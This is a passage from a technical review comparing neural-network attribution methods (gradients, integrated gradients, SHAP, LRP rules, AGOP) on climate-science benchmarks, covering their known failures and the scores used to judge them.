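Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes reply that the comparison is fair if the network is almost perfect, so they train on far more data than real climate records contain. This helps because real neighbouring points are not exact copies of each other, and over a million maps the network can learn from their small differences which point the function uses. The problem isn't completely solved, and they accept that even a perfect explanation method could not reach a correlation of 1 with the known contributions. Comparing the methods is safer than relying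 on their individual scores, since they all explain the same network.

The 2026 framework uses artificial data, so it can change inputs without creating unrealistic ones, and it derives the right answer from the network's own responses.

### Artificial sea surface temperatures

The 2021 benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues, which served earlier to contrast gradients with attributions, imitates the prediction of a regional climate variable from monthly sea surface temperature anomalies. They drew a million random maps on a 10-degree grid, using the correlations between places in the observed record. The output is a sum with one term for each of the 458 grid points:

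F = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each function Cᵢ depends on only one grid point and is zero when the anomaly there is zero. With a zero baseline, the contribution of point i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ), regardless of the values at the other points. SHAP values and integrated gradients would both give exactly this contribution for F.

Each Cᵢ consists of straight segments that meet at five bends, one of them at zero, so a warm anomaly can have a stronger effect than an equally large cold one, just as El Niño and La Niña have unequal effects on rainfall outside the tropics. Mamalakis and colleagues drew the slopes at random but gave neighbouring points similar slopes. They trained a dense network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps and tested it on the rest.

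The bends in Cᵢ can make input times gradient give the wrong contribution. Suppose Cᵢ has a slope of 2 up to an anomaly of 1 and a slope of −1 beyond it. At an anomaly of 2, the true contribution is 2 − 1 = 1, but the gradient is −1, so input times gradient gives −2, which has the wrong sign. Integrated gradients multiplies the anomaly by the average slope, 0.5, and gives the correct value, 1.

In the test, however, integrated gradients and input times gradient both had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the truth, so errors of this kind made little difference to the scores. Integrated gradients are exact for a sum like F, apart from small numerical errors, so their correlation must be below 1 mostly because the network had learned a slightly different function. For one test map, F is 0.066 and the network predicts 0.080. Input times gradient had a lower average correlation, about 0.55,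 when applied to the less accurate linear regression.

The z rule also reached about 0.8, as expected in a ReLU network, and so did occlusion, which sets one grid point to zero at a time and records the change in the output. Ancona and colleagues had shown that all four methods multiply the input by some version of the gradient, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule did worse. In one test map, the Atlantic lowered the output, but the rule marked the whole Atlantic as raising it. Its correlation with the truth was 0.58 even after Mamalakis and colleagues removed the signs from the true contributions. Over the test set, its maps matched the absolute contributions better than the positive ones, so the rule marks opposing evidence as support rather than simply leaving it out.

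In the small ReLU network from the LRP section, the rule follows only the path through h₁, so it gives x₂ a positive relevance even though x₂ lowers the output overall. Testing the rule on a linear regression will not reveal this problem, because a linear model has only one path from each input. Mamalakis and colleagues found that, for a linear model, the rule marked only the points with positive contributions.

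### Circles and squares

The first benchmark, a sum over separate grid points, suits a dense network, but scientists use CNNs to find spatial patterns. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore built a second benchmark in 2022 from images of 65 by 65 pixels. Each image contains a random number of circles and squares, with random sizes and positions. Pixels inside a shape have the value 1 and all others 0. The CNN has to decide which type of shape covers more area.

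The right answer again comes from summing the evidence for squares. Each pixel contributes +1 if it belongs to a square, −1 if it belongs to a circle and 0 otherwise. In one image the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, so the total is 90 and the answer is "squares". A pixel with value 1 can count for or against squares depending on its neighbours, and a CNN can learn this from the shapes.

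The CNN has three convolutional layers, each followed by max pooling, and three dense layers. After training on 450,000 images, it classified over 99% of 50,000 test images correctly. The table compares the correlations with the truth in the two benchmarks.

| Method | Dense network, sea surface temperatures | CNN, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | about 0 | not comparable, measures sensitivity |
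| Input times gradient, z rule | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Integrated gradients | about 0.8 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Deep SHAP | not tested | 0.5–0.6 |
| Alpha-1-beta-0 rule | 0.58 with signs removed (one map) | 0.1–0.2 |
| Composite rule (z in dense layers, alpha-1-beta-0 in convolutions) | not tested | 0.8–0.9 |
| Composite rule with a flat first layer | not tested | about 0.7 |

The CNN values come from a few example images, but over many images the composite rule also did best and the alpha-1-beta-0 rule worst. The z rule was among the best methods for the dense network but only average for the CNN, so a ranking from one architecture doesn't carry over to another.

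The correct explanation is also less certain here than for the temperature maps. The CNN only has to decide which total is larger, so it does not have to give every pixel of a square the same weight. It might recognise squares by their corners and estimate the area from the distance between them. A correct explanation would then highlight the corners and get a mediocre score. The composite rule's high score suggests that this CNN did draw evidence from the whole shapes, although smoothing by the rule could also have produced that score.

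### Gradient shattering

The noise in several of the CNN's maps comes partly from gradient shattering, the noise that builds up in the gradients of deep networks. Each ReLU unit switches a part of the gradient on or off, and additional layers multiply the number of places where this happens. A function made from two ReLU units shows the mechanism:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 0.5)

Between x = 0 and x = 1, the function t rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, with slopes of 2 and −2. A network that applies t three times in a row rises from 0 to 1 and falls back four times, with slopes of 8 and −8. Its output is 0.8 with a gradient of 8 at x = 0.1, and 0.4 with a gradient of −8 at x = 0.2. Ten layers would give slopes of 1,024 and −1,024, although the output would stay between 0 and 1.

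Trained networks are not this regular, but the effect on a map is similar. Neighbouring grid points send their signals through different combinations of active units, so their gradients can differ in size and sign even if the points have the same anomaly. This directly affects gradient maps, input times gradient and the z rule. Integrated gradients average over the zigzags along their path, which would solve the problem for t, but averaging was not enough for the deeper CNN for atmospheric rivers, which has thousands of inputs.

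The alpha-1-beta-0 and composite rules avoid most of this noise. Mamalakis and colleagues list Deep SHAP among the methods affected by shattering. Its maps of the circles and squares were noisy, but its map of atmospheric rivers was one of the clearer ones, so how much shattering affects Deep SHAP seems to depend on the network.

### Loss of sign

The alpha-1-beta-0 rule gives a whole map one sign (see the LRP section). In the images, it marked both circles and squares as evidence for whichever class the CNN had chosen, so the map did not show that the two shapes were evidence for different classes. PatternAttribution, a related method that first estimates which part of the input carries information, also gave positive values to shapes that counted against the decision. Its correlation with the known correct answer was about 0.4.

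This failure would be hard to notice in a climate application, because a map of the 1990s with positive values in the tropics and over Eurasia looks plausible even if one of the two regions was evidence for another decade.

### Blindness to zero inputs

In the shift test from the LRP section, several methods highlighted only the outlines of shapes whose pixels had the value zero. Mamalakis and colleagues found the same effect in a new CNN trained on the shifted images from the start, so adjusting the biases didn't cause it.

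Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin is a shift of the same kind. Input times gradient gives no attribution to a grid point at exactly 0 °C, but it may give a large one to the same point at 273.15 K, even though the climate and the predictions are unchanged.

Mamalakis and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that computes the sum of the cosines of its inputs. If all inputs are zero, each contributes cos(0) = 1 to the output, but input times gradient gives every input an attribution of zero. These zeros are wrong only if the attributions should add up to the output itself. They are correct relative to an all-zero baseline, because the input here is identical to that baseline.

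With integrated gradients, the analyst can correct for the shift by moving the baseline along with the data. For the shifted images, a baseline of −1 would restore the original map exactly. Input times gradient and the z rule have no adjustable baseline, so the analyst has to rescale the data. Deep SHAP gave similar maps before and after the shift because it measures contributions against values from the training data.

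These methods always assign zero contribution to a pixel whose value is zero. In the original images, this was correct for every empty pixel, since both its value and its true contribution were zero. The methods' scores of 0.5 to 0.6 are therefore somewhat inflated.

### Atmospheric rivers

To see whether the same failures occur with climate data, Mamalakis and colleagues used ClimateNet, a set of only 456 simulated days on which experts have marked atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones. They cut each world map into six parts, which gave 2,370 training maps and 366 test maps, and trained a CNN to classify each map as containing zero, one, or at least two atmospheric rivers. It classified 62% of the test maps correctly.

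The expert labels can't serve as the right answer, because the CNN may use information from outside the rivers. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore didn't score the methods, but examined one map with two rivers that the CNN had classified correctly. This CNN is almost twice as deep as the one for circles and squares. The gradient, input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z rule all produced noise. The composite rule and Deep SHAP highlighted the two bands of eastward wind that belonged to the rivers. With the flat rule in the first layer, the explanation showed two patterns close to the experts' outlines. Explaining the rejected class "no river" gave roughly the same patterns with the opposite sign.

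The noise is convincing evidence of gradient shattering, since it appeared in exactly the methods that depend on the local gradient. The evidence for the composite rule is weaker, because its map looks right only in that it shows the rivers, and the benchmarks were meant to replace this kind of judgement. The CNN gets 38% of the maps wrong, so it may well rely on features other than the rivers too.

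Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task and recommend applying several and interpreting the results together. This works only if the analyst knows which methods are closely related, because four noisy maps from the gradient family do not outweigh one legible map from the composite rule.

### What correlated inputs do to the maps

The benchmarks so far used so much data that the network had little freedom to learn a different function. Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, deliberately gave it that freedom. They used the artificial sea surface temperatures again, with 460 ocean points, and strengthened the correlations between the points in nine steps. Each step mixes the previous correlation matrix with a matrix of ones:

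Σᵢ = (1 − wᵢ) · Σᵢ₋₁ + wᵢ · (matrix of ones)

With w = 0.1, a correlation of 0.2 between two points rises to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. In the last steps, nearly all points warm and cool together, which does not happen in a real ocean.

For every step they generated training sets of 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million maps, and trained ten dense networks on each set, varying only the random starting weights. They explained the resulting 360 networks with the gradient, input times gradient and KernelSHAP.

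Stronger correlation did not lower the average agreement between the attribution maps and the true contributions. With 1,000 training maps, the average rose at first, probably because smoother maps made the task easier to learn. But the spread also grew, sharply from the sixth step, with some explanations matching the truth very well and others hardly at all. With a million training maps, the agreement stayed high at every step. Climate scientists usually have closer to 1,000 maps than a million. Barnes and colleagues and Bommer and colleagues, for example, each had a few thousand for the dating task.

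The spread may arise because the attribution methods fail when inputs are correlated, or because the networks learned different functions, which the methods explain correctly. Krell and colleagues favour the second reason and give two pieces of evidence. The first is a faithfulness score, which compares the attributions of randomly chosen grid points with the change in the prediction when these points are set to zero. The score hardly changed as the correlations grew.

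They also computed SHAP values for blocks of grid points, from 2 by 2 to 8 by 8, either by treating each block as one input or by adding up the values of its single points. The two calculations gave nearly identical results. This is further evidence that correlations between neighbouring points did not distort the single-point values, because otherwise the results should have differed.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because in a sum of separate terms the SHAP value of a group always equals the sum of its members' values, however strongly they are correlated. The networks had learned something close to such a sum, so the two calculations had to agree. They can differ when inputs interact, as in the product x₁x₂x₃ in the section on choosing groups. Krell and colleagues had found large differences in an earlier study of FogNet, a CNN that forecasts coastal fog, where different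 groupings could lead to opposite descriptions of the model. They acknowledge that their later results may depend on the additive function and the dense network.

Grouping points into 2 by 2 blocks did substantially raise the agreement with the truth, and the networks also agreed more with each other. One network may rely on a grid point and another on its neighbour, and a block that contains both gets the same total. For this purpose it didn't matter whether the grouping came before or after the SHAP calculation, so an analyst can add up the values of an existing map. The improvement was greatest where the correlations were strong. Grouping only removes differences within a block, so it can't help when two networks rely on distant regions that El Niño links.

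Across input maps, the more closely the ten networks' explanations agreed with one another, the more closely they tended to match the truth. This suggests that an analyst working with real data can train several networks from different starting weights and treat large differences between their explanation maps as a warning that the data do not determine the explanation. Agreement is less conclusive, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong function, for example if training favors smooth weights in all of them.

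Other benchmarks have given less reassuring results for the methods themselves. In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021), which uses small artificial datasets outside climate science, explanations generally became less faithful as the inputs became more correlated. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, scored up to 90% lower when the inputs were almost perfectly correlated. Krell and colleagues also tried LIME, found practically no agreement with the true contributions and left it out. The methods they kept may therefore be the more robust ones.

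### Explanations derived from the equations of a chaotic system

A sum of separate terms has no interactions between inputs, but the atmosphere is full of them. Higgs and colleagues therefore used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of a convecting fluid:

- dx/dt = 10(y − x)
- dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
- dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

The path of the point (x, y, z) forms two lobes, like the wings of a butterfly. The point circles in one lobe for a while and then crosses to the other. A tiny change in its position near the centre can determine which lobe it circles next.

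They trained a dense network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it explained 99.99% of the variance. The equations can also be used to calculate how a small change in the initial state alters the forecast. This calculation, which meteorologists call a tangent-linear model, gives the true sensitivities without using the network.

Such a system has no single set of true attributions, as the second equation shows. At the state (2, 1, 20), dy/dt is 2 × 8 − 1 = 15. With a baseline of zero, the main types of explanation give the following values.

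| Explanation of dy/dt = 15 | x | y | z | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 8 | −1 | −2 | – |
| Input times gradient | 16 | −1 | −40 | −25 |
| SHAP values and integrated gradients | 36 | −1 | −20 | 15 |

All three rows are exact results for the same equation, so Higgs and colleagues built a separate reference for each family of methods. For the gradient, they used the tangent-linear model itself. For input times gradient and LRP, they multiplied this model by the state. For integrated gradients and SHAP values, they averaged it along the path from the baseline, which here is the mean state.

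Each family of methods matched its own reference best. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with those in the matching reference, excluding the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with those in a reference from another family. A scientist who checks SHAP values against a physical sensitivity may therefore reject a correct explanation. Agreement in sign is a much weaker test. It was 0.90 to 1.00 for the matching reference but still 0.65 to 0.76 for others, because the equations fix many of the signs in advance.

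Methods within a family can also differ. The gamma rule matched input times gradient as closely as the epsilon rule did, with a correlation of 0.95, compared with the 0.68 reported earlier for the alpha-1-beta-0 rule. Higgs and colleagues used the gamma and alpha-1-beta-0 rules in only one layer, and they expect the gap to widen in larger networks.

Most surprisingly, the explanations were closer to their physical references near the centre, where the forecasts were slightly worse, than in the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Any model of a chaotic system would forecast less well near the centre, where small changes grow quickly in some directions and hardly at all in others. For six of the seven methods, all but the alpha-1-beta-0 rule, the mismatch between explanation and reference fell clearly as the flow became more uneven in this way, with rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80.

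Higgs and colleagues attribute this to how errors grow. In the lobes, wrong sensitivities do little harm to a forecast, so training barely corrects them. Near the centre, a network with the wrong sensitivities would soon predict the wrong lobe. This explanation must be broadly right for the gradient, because backpropagation returns the network's exact sensitivities and any mismatch comes from what the network has learned. The size of the effect is less certain. The measure of mismatch compares the direction of two sets of numbers, so where one strong response dominates, a network can score well by getting that response right. The link between the unevenness of the flow and the forecast error was also weak, with a rank correlation of 0.23.

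Lorenz-63 is a favourable test case because it has three inputs, known equations and plentiful data. Full weather models have only approximate tangent-linear models, which mostly provide reference values for sensitivities. If a network can forecast Lorenz-63 almost perfectly and still have the wrong sensitivities in the system's calmest regions, high accuracy on climate maps can't guarantee that an attribution map reflects the physics.

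### Known failures and their signs

An analyst can see some of these failures in a single map, but can find others only by repeating the calculation or changing the target, the units or the network.

| Method | Known failure | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures sensitivity, not attribution | Values don't add up to the prediction; signs can be opposite to those of an attribution map |
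| Gradient, input times gradient, z rule, integrated gradients | Gradient shattering in deep networks | Speckled map with neighbouring points of opposite sign |
| Input times gradient, most LRP rules | Blindness to zero inputs | Blank areas or bare outlines where inputs are zero; the map changes with the units |
| Integrated gradients | No attribution where the input equals the baseline | Blank areas that move when the baseline changes |
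| Alpha-1-beta-0 rule | Loss of sign | One colour over the whole map, which flips when the class score is negative |
| Composite rule with a flat first layer | Loss of detail | Coarse patterns, identical for all variables |
| Deep SHAP | Noise in some CNNs | Speckle within otherwise plausible patterns |
| KernelSHAP | Too few sampled subsets | The map changes when the analyst runs it again; for 460 points, 5,000 samples were too few and 10,000 were enough |
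| All methods, correlated inputs and few training maps | Networks learn different functions | Networks with different starting weights give different maps |
| All methods, calm regions of a chaotic system | The network has learned the wrong sensitivities | No sign in the map or the forecast error; only a comparison with the equations reveals it |

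## Comparing explanations across dense networks, convolutional networks and transformers

In a benchmark, researchers can recognise a wrong attribution map because they know the function behind the data. For real climate data or a full simulation, they have no known answer to check the maps against, and the maps often disagree. In the dating task, Bommer and colleagues used the z rule and DeepSHAP, both relative to a map of zeros, to explain one dense network's prediction for a simulated map of the year 2068. The two explanations look alike over Australia and around Antarctica but have opposite signs in parts of the North Atlantic, where the simulation has a patch of cooling. One suggests that the cooling helped the network recognise the decade, and the other that it counted against it.

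### Three sources of disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this situation in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at work. Of the 25, 22 almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most consider two explanations to disagree when they have different top features, rank them in a different order or give them opposite signs. All but one thought that attribution values can't be compared between methods.

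Krishna and colleagues' scores for comparing explanations include feature agreement, the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement, which also requires those features to have the same position in both rankings. Suppose one method ranks the North Atlantic, the tropical Pacific and Siberia highest, in that order, and another ranks the tropical Pacific, the North Atlantic and Australia highest. Their feature agreement is 2/3 and their rank agreement is 0. The scores work better for regions than for single grid points, because a narrow peak that moves by one point can reduce the agreement to zero without changing what a climatologist would conclude.

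In a separate survey, 24 data scientists looked at pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to trust. In 86% of answers, they either followed an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

The interviews were about different methods applied to the same model. Two networks can also produce different maps because they have different architectures, or because they started from different random weights. An analyst can separate these effects by changing one thing at a time:

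- To measure the effect of the method, keep the trained network, the input, the output target and the baseline, and change only the method.
- To measure the effect of the training run, keep the architecture, the data and the method, and train again with different random numbers.
- To measure the effect of the architecture, compare the maps of two architectures, then check whether they differ more than the maps of two training runs of the same architecture.

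For example, if the explanation maps of two dense networks from different training runs have a correlation of 0.7, and those of a dense network and a CNN have a correlation of 0.65, the architecture adds little to the difference between maps. If the maps of the two dense networks had a correlation of 0.95, the same 0.65 would be strong evidence that the architecture affects the explanations.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

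The networks being compared should have similar skill, since a weaker network may rely on different regions only because it has learned less. Bommer and colleagues trained 50 dense networks and 50 CNNs. The dense networks assigned 67% of the test maps to the right decade, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the CNNs 71%, with a standard deviation of 2. The typical error in the predicted year was 5.1 years for the dense networks and 4.5 years for the CNNs.

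The explanations should also cover the same input maps. If each network is explained only on the maps it dated correctly, the average explanations may differ simply because the two sets of maps contain different years. The simplest solution is to use only the maps that both networks dated correctly. Bommer and colleagues sampled from each network's correct predictions, but they got similar results for the dense network when they repeated the scoring on samples that included incorrect predictions.

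Maps from methods with different output scales need a common normalisation before they can be compared, but normalising can distort a map. Bommer and colleagues divided the positive values in each map by the largest positive value, and the negative values by the absolute value of the most negative one. A map with the values 4, 2 and −1 becomes 1, 0.5 and −1, so weak opposing evidence looks as strong as the strongest supporting evidence. Dividing every value by the largest absolute value gives 1, 0.5 and −0.25, which keeps the proportions.

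### Variation between training runs

Krell and colleagues found a large spread between dense networks that differed only in their starting weights, when the training data were few and strongly correlated. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) examined where such differences come from, outside climate science, in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. The Rashomon effect is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but work differently. They trained pools of 100 networks and varied either the starting weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They used dense networks for three tabular datasets and a 20-layer convolutional network for two sets of photographs.

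Apicella and colleagues then took pairs of similarly accurate networks that predicted the same class for an input, explained both with the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and LRP, and measured how much the top 5% to 25% of input features overlapped. For the dense networks, changing the starting weights generally reduced this overlap more than changing the data order or dropout. These differences were smaller for the convolutional networks, although the experiment can't show whether this comes from the architecture or from the photographs. On photographs of clothing, the networks' accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, but their explanations still differed, and Apicella and colleagues conclude that such networks are not interchangeable.

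Transformers can vary even more. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) sorts vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, into three regimes called aligned explainability, inverted explainability and unexplainability. In one configuration, three training runs on the same data produced one network in each regime. The composition of the training data made some regimes more likely but did not determine the outcome.

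Comparing regions may reduce these differences. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) scored image regions by their attributions and measured the correlation between different models' region rankings. These correlations stayed fairly stable when two types of CNN were retrained from different starting weights, although attribution maps are known to vary between runs. Similarly, Krell and colleagues found that blocks of grid points gave more consistent explanations than single points.

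Some explanation methods also add randomness. KernelSHAP, for example, relies on random samples, so running it twice on the same network can give different explanations. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared this effect with that of retraining on four tabular datasets, using baseline sets of 100 examples. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets (392 and 988 examples), and random sampling caused more on the two large ones (about 45,000 each). For a transformer trained on one of the large datasets, the top-ranked input differed in 43% of comparisons between two KernelSHAP runs on the same network and prediction.

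The usual distance between the two lists of SHAP values did not reveal this problem because it was almost always small. When several inputs have similar SHAP values, a small change can reorder them. Hwang and colleagues also replaced the random examples with a few cluster averages. The explanations then hardly changed between runs, but on one large dataset 78% to 90% of them had top-three lists that differed substantially from those computed with the full training set as the baseline.

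Climate datasets with a few thousand maps are closer in size to the small tabular datasets, which suggests that variation from retraining is the greater concern. The comparison is rough because the tabular datasets have only 8 to 16 inputs. The gradient, LRP and integrated gradients with a fixed baseline have no random step, so an analyst only needs to repeat the training to measure how much their explanations vary. Explaining many networks sampled from a Bayesian neural network also gives a spread of explanations.

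### Five properties and a skill score

Since the right explanation is unknown, Bommer and colleagues scored explanations by properties that a good one should have. They compared ten methods on the dating task from earlier work by Labe and Barnes. Six are attribution methods: input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and three versions of LRP (the z, alpha-1-beta-0 and composite rules). The other four measure sensitivity and consist of the gradient itself and three methods that average many gradients to reduce noise. SmoothGrad adds noise to the input, NoiseGrad multiplies the weights by random factors, and FusionGrad does both.

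Robustness is the degree to which an explanation stays the same under small changes of the input. One of the two metrics, the local Lipschitz estimate, adds small random noise δ to the map x ten times and takes the largest relative change in the explanation Φ:

max ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x + δ)‖ / ‖δ‖

The other metric, average sensitivity, uses the average change instead of the largest.

Faithfulness is how much the prediction changes when the inputs marked as important are altered. The ROAD metric (short for "remove and debias") replaces the top 1% of grid points, then the top 2%, and so on up to 50%, and measures the share of cases in which the network still predicts the same decade. If the explanation is faithful, this share falls quickly. Faithfulness correlation works like the faithfulness score of Krell and colleagues, here using random sets of 40 grid points.

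Complexity measures whether the attributions in a map are concentrated in a few strong features. One metric is the entropy of the attributions, which is high when they are spread evenly. The other is sparseness, which applies the Gini index, a measure of income inequality, to the attributions.

Localisation measures how much the highest attributions overlap a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic between 20° and 60°N. The two localisation metrics differ only in how many grid points they count.

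Randomisation tests whether an explanation changes when it should. The parameter randomisation test, described in the LRP section, is scored here by correlating the maps from before and after the weights change. The random logit test explains a randomly chosen decade instead of the predicted one.

These metrics have different ranges, and for some a perfect score is 0 and for others 1. Bommer and colleagues therefore converted each value q into a skill score, as weather forecasters do, by comparing it with the value q_r of a map of random numbers:

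skill = 1 − q/q_r if the perfect value is 0

skill = (q − q_r)/(1 − q_r) if the perfect value is 1

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the random map, and a negative value is worse than the random map. For example, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 have a Gini index of about 0.33, so an explanation with an index of 0.6 has a skill of (0.6 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.4. The reference for the randomisation tests is a random map that never changes, because that is the worst case for those tests.

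| Property | Skill for the dense network | What differed for the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 0.85 to 0.93 for all methods | Generally lower, with large differences between methods; composite rule best |
| Faithfulness | Up to 0.6 for input times gradient, integrated gradients and the z rule; up to 0.42 for alpha-1-beta-0; lower for sensitivity methods, some negative | Similar order, but DeepSHAP and the composite rule did poorly for attribution methods |
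| Complexity | Near 0 for entropy; up to 0.47 for sparseness, with attribution methods ahead | Alpha-1-beta-0 and DeepSHAP lost their advantage |
| Localisation | Low for all methods; alpha-1-beta-0 best | Low for all methods; FusionGrad best, composite rule worst, alpha-1-beta-0 second worst |
| Randomisation | 0.58 to 0.99 for perturbed weights, with sensitivity methods ahead; 0.10 to 0.58 for a random decade | Sensitivity methods still ahead for perturbed weights |

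The explanation methods ranked broadly the same for faithfulness and randomisation on the dense network and the CNN, but the results for robustness, complexity and localisation differed. Bommer and colleagues attribute these differences to the patterns the networks learn. The CNN's explanations mark clusters of neighbouring grid points, while the dense network's can change from one point to the next. The error bars reflect variation across 50 explained maps but not across repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences between the architectures could come from the particular networks they explained.

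The low faithfulness of the composite rule seems to contradict Mamalakis and colleagues, whose benchmark with circles and squares ranked it first. But their CNN had three convolutional layers, while the one for the dating task has one. Gradient shattering, which the composite rule is meant to suppress, is probably a minor problem in such a shallow CNN, so the rule removes detail without much benefit.

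Attribution and sensitivity methods differ in faithfulness partly because of how the test is defined. If the output is x₁ and the anomaly is −2, setting x₁ to zero raises the output by 2. The attribution, −2, correctly gives the anomaly's contribution, while the gradient, +1, has the opposite sign. The test can penalize even an exact attribution, because the replacement values here were random numbers between 0 and 1, which are warmer than average, while attributions measure contributions relative to 0. For example, an anomaly of 0.2 has an attribution of 0.2, but replacing it with 0.5 raises the output by 0.3, as if the grid point had been lowering it.

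### Choosing a method by its scores

Bommer and colleagues recommend the following procedure:

1. Decide which properties matter for the task. Localisation, for example, is of little use if nobody can name the important region in advance.
2. Calculate the skill scores of several methods for these properties.
3. Choose the method with the best scores or ranks, or combine methods with different strengths.

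For the dense network, they wanted an explanation that is robust across climate ensemble members, concise, faithful and responsive to changes in the weights. They chose the z rule and suggested adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad, because the z rule did worse on randomisation. They concluded from the z-rule map that the network relies heavily on the cooling patch in the North Atlantic.

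The procedure narrows the choice less than it appears to. Robustness hardly distinguished the methods, and the z rule is equivalent to input times gradient in a ReLU network, so their similar scores are not independent evidence. The scores also don't settle the opening example. DeepSHAP was also among the most faithful methods for the dense network, yet its signs in parts of the North Atlantic are the opposite of those from the z rule. ROAD measures whether the network still predicts the same decade after the top-ranked points across the whole map are removed, so it can't show which method has the right sign in one region.

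### Three networks with equal skill on El Niño

Hui and colleagues extended the comparison to a transformer. They simulated 12,000 years with the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified model of the tropical Pacific, and trained networks to forecast the average sea surface temperature anomaly in the eastern equatorial Pacific. The 2,162 inputs consist of two numbers for the season and maps of sea surface temperature, two components of the ocean currents and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between warm surface water and cold deep water.

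The dense network has 236,601 weights, the CNN 217,917 and the vision transformer 211,777. After training on 10,000 simulated years, all three accounted for more than 95% of the variance in forecasts ten months ahead. Their explanations of the most extreme El Niño in the test data, an anomaly of 4.45 °C, still looked different.

To compare the explanations, Hui and colleagues scale each one to a pattern e of length 1 and calculate four scores, each with a best value of 1. Here μ is the average state.

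- Sensitivity measures how strongly the forecast f responds to a small step along the pattern: |∇f(x) · e| / ‖∇f(x)‖. The gradient scores 1 by definition.
- Attribution measures how well the pattern reproduces the forecast. It keeps only the part of the anomaly that lies along the pattern, α = e · (x − μ), and computes R = [f(μ + αe) − f(μ)] / [f(x) − f(μ)]. The score is R, or 1/R if R is above 1 or below −1, so doubling and halving the forecast both score 0.5.
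- Robustness is the average of e(x) · e(z) over the 1% of training states z that are closest to x.
- Coherence compares each value with its neighbours. It is the sum of the products of neighbouring values, divided by the value it would have if neighbours were identical. On a row of three points, (1, 1, 1) scores 1 and (1, −1, 1) scores −1.

For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), SHAP values and integrated gradients give the attributions (1, 1), which divide the output correctly but score 0 on both sensitivity and attribution.

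The table gives the scores for the extreme El Niño. AGOP is a method that Hui and colleagues introduce themselves.

| Score | Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | GradientSHAP | AGOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Dense | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity | CNN | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sensitivity | Transformer | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Attribution | Dense | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
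| Attribution | CNN | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Robustness | Dense | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Robustness | CNN | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Robustness | Transformer | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Coherence | Dense | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Coherence | CNN | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Coherence | Transformer | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

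The gradient pattern reproduces most of the dense network's forecast but almost none of the transformer's. The transformer has the highest attribution score for integrated gradients and GradientSHAP. A ranking of these methods from one architecture would therefore be wrong for another, even though the architectures forecast about equally well.

The transformer's maps have the lowest coherence with every method. The transformer divides the ocean into 90 patches of two by three grid points, and its AGOP map of the thermocline has visible blocks with no obvious physical meaning. All four methods use the network's exact gradients, so the blocks probably show accurately how this transformer responds to its inputs, even if they do not match any physical pattern in the Pacific.

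The methods also disagree more for longer forecasts. Averaged over five CNNs from different training runs, all four methods had a robustness of 0.94 to 1.00 and a coherence of 0.85 to 0.90 one month ahead. At twelve months, the gradient, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP fell to between 0.38 and 0.55 on both scores, while AGOP had a robustness of 0.80 and a coherence of 0.72. The one-month forecast depends mainly on existing surface temperatures, while the ten-month forecast depends more on the thermocline and the currents. The choice of method therefore matters most for the long forecasts, which scientists understand least.

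### The average gradient outer product

AGOP stands for average gradient outer product. It combines gradients from the whole training set, because a single gradient can be noisy. Averaging them directly would cancel opposite signs. For f = x², the gradient is −2 at x = −1 and 2 at x = 1, with an average of 0, although the function responds strongly at both points. AGOP averages products of gradients instead:

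M = (1/n) Σⱼ ∇f(zⱼ) ∇f(zⱼ)ᵀ

The entry of this matrix for two grid points is the average product of their derivatives. It is large and negative if warming one point and warming the other usually have strong opposite effects on the forecast. The explanation for a state x is

e(x) = M^½ (x − μ) / ‖M^½ (x − μ)‖

where M^½ is the matrix that gives M when multiplied by itself. The calculation strengthens the parts of the anomaly that lie along directions to which the network is usually sensitive, and weakens the rest.

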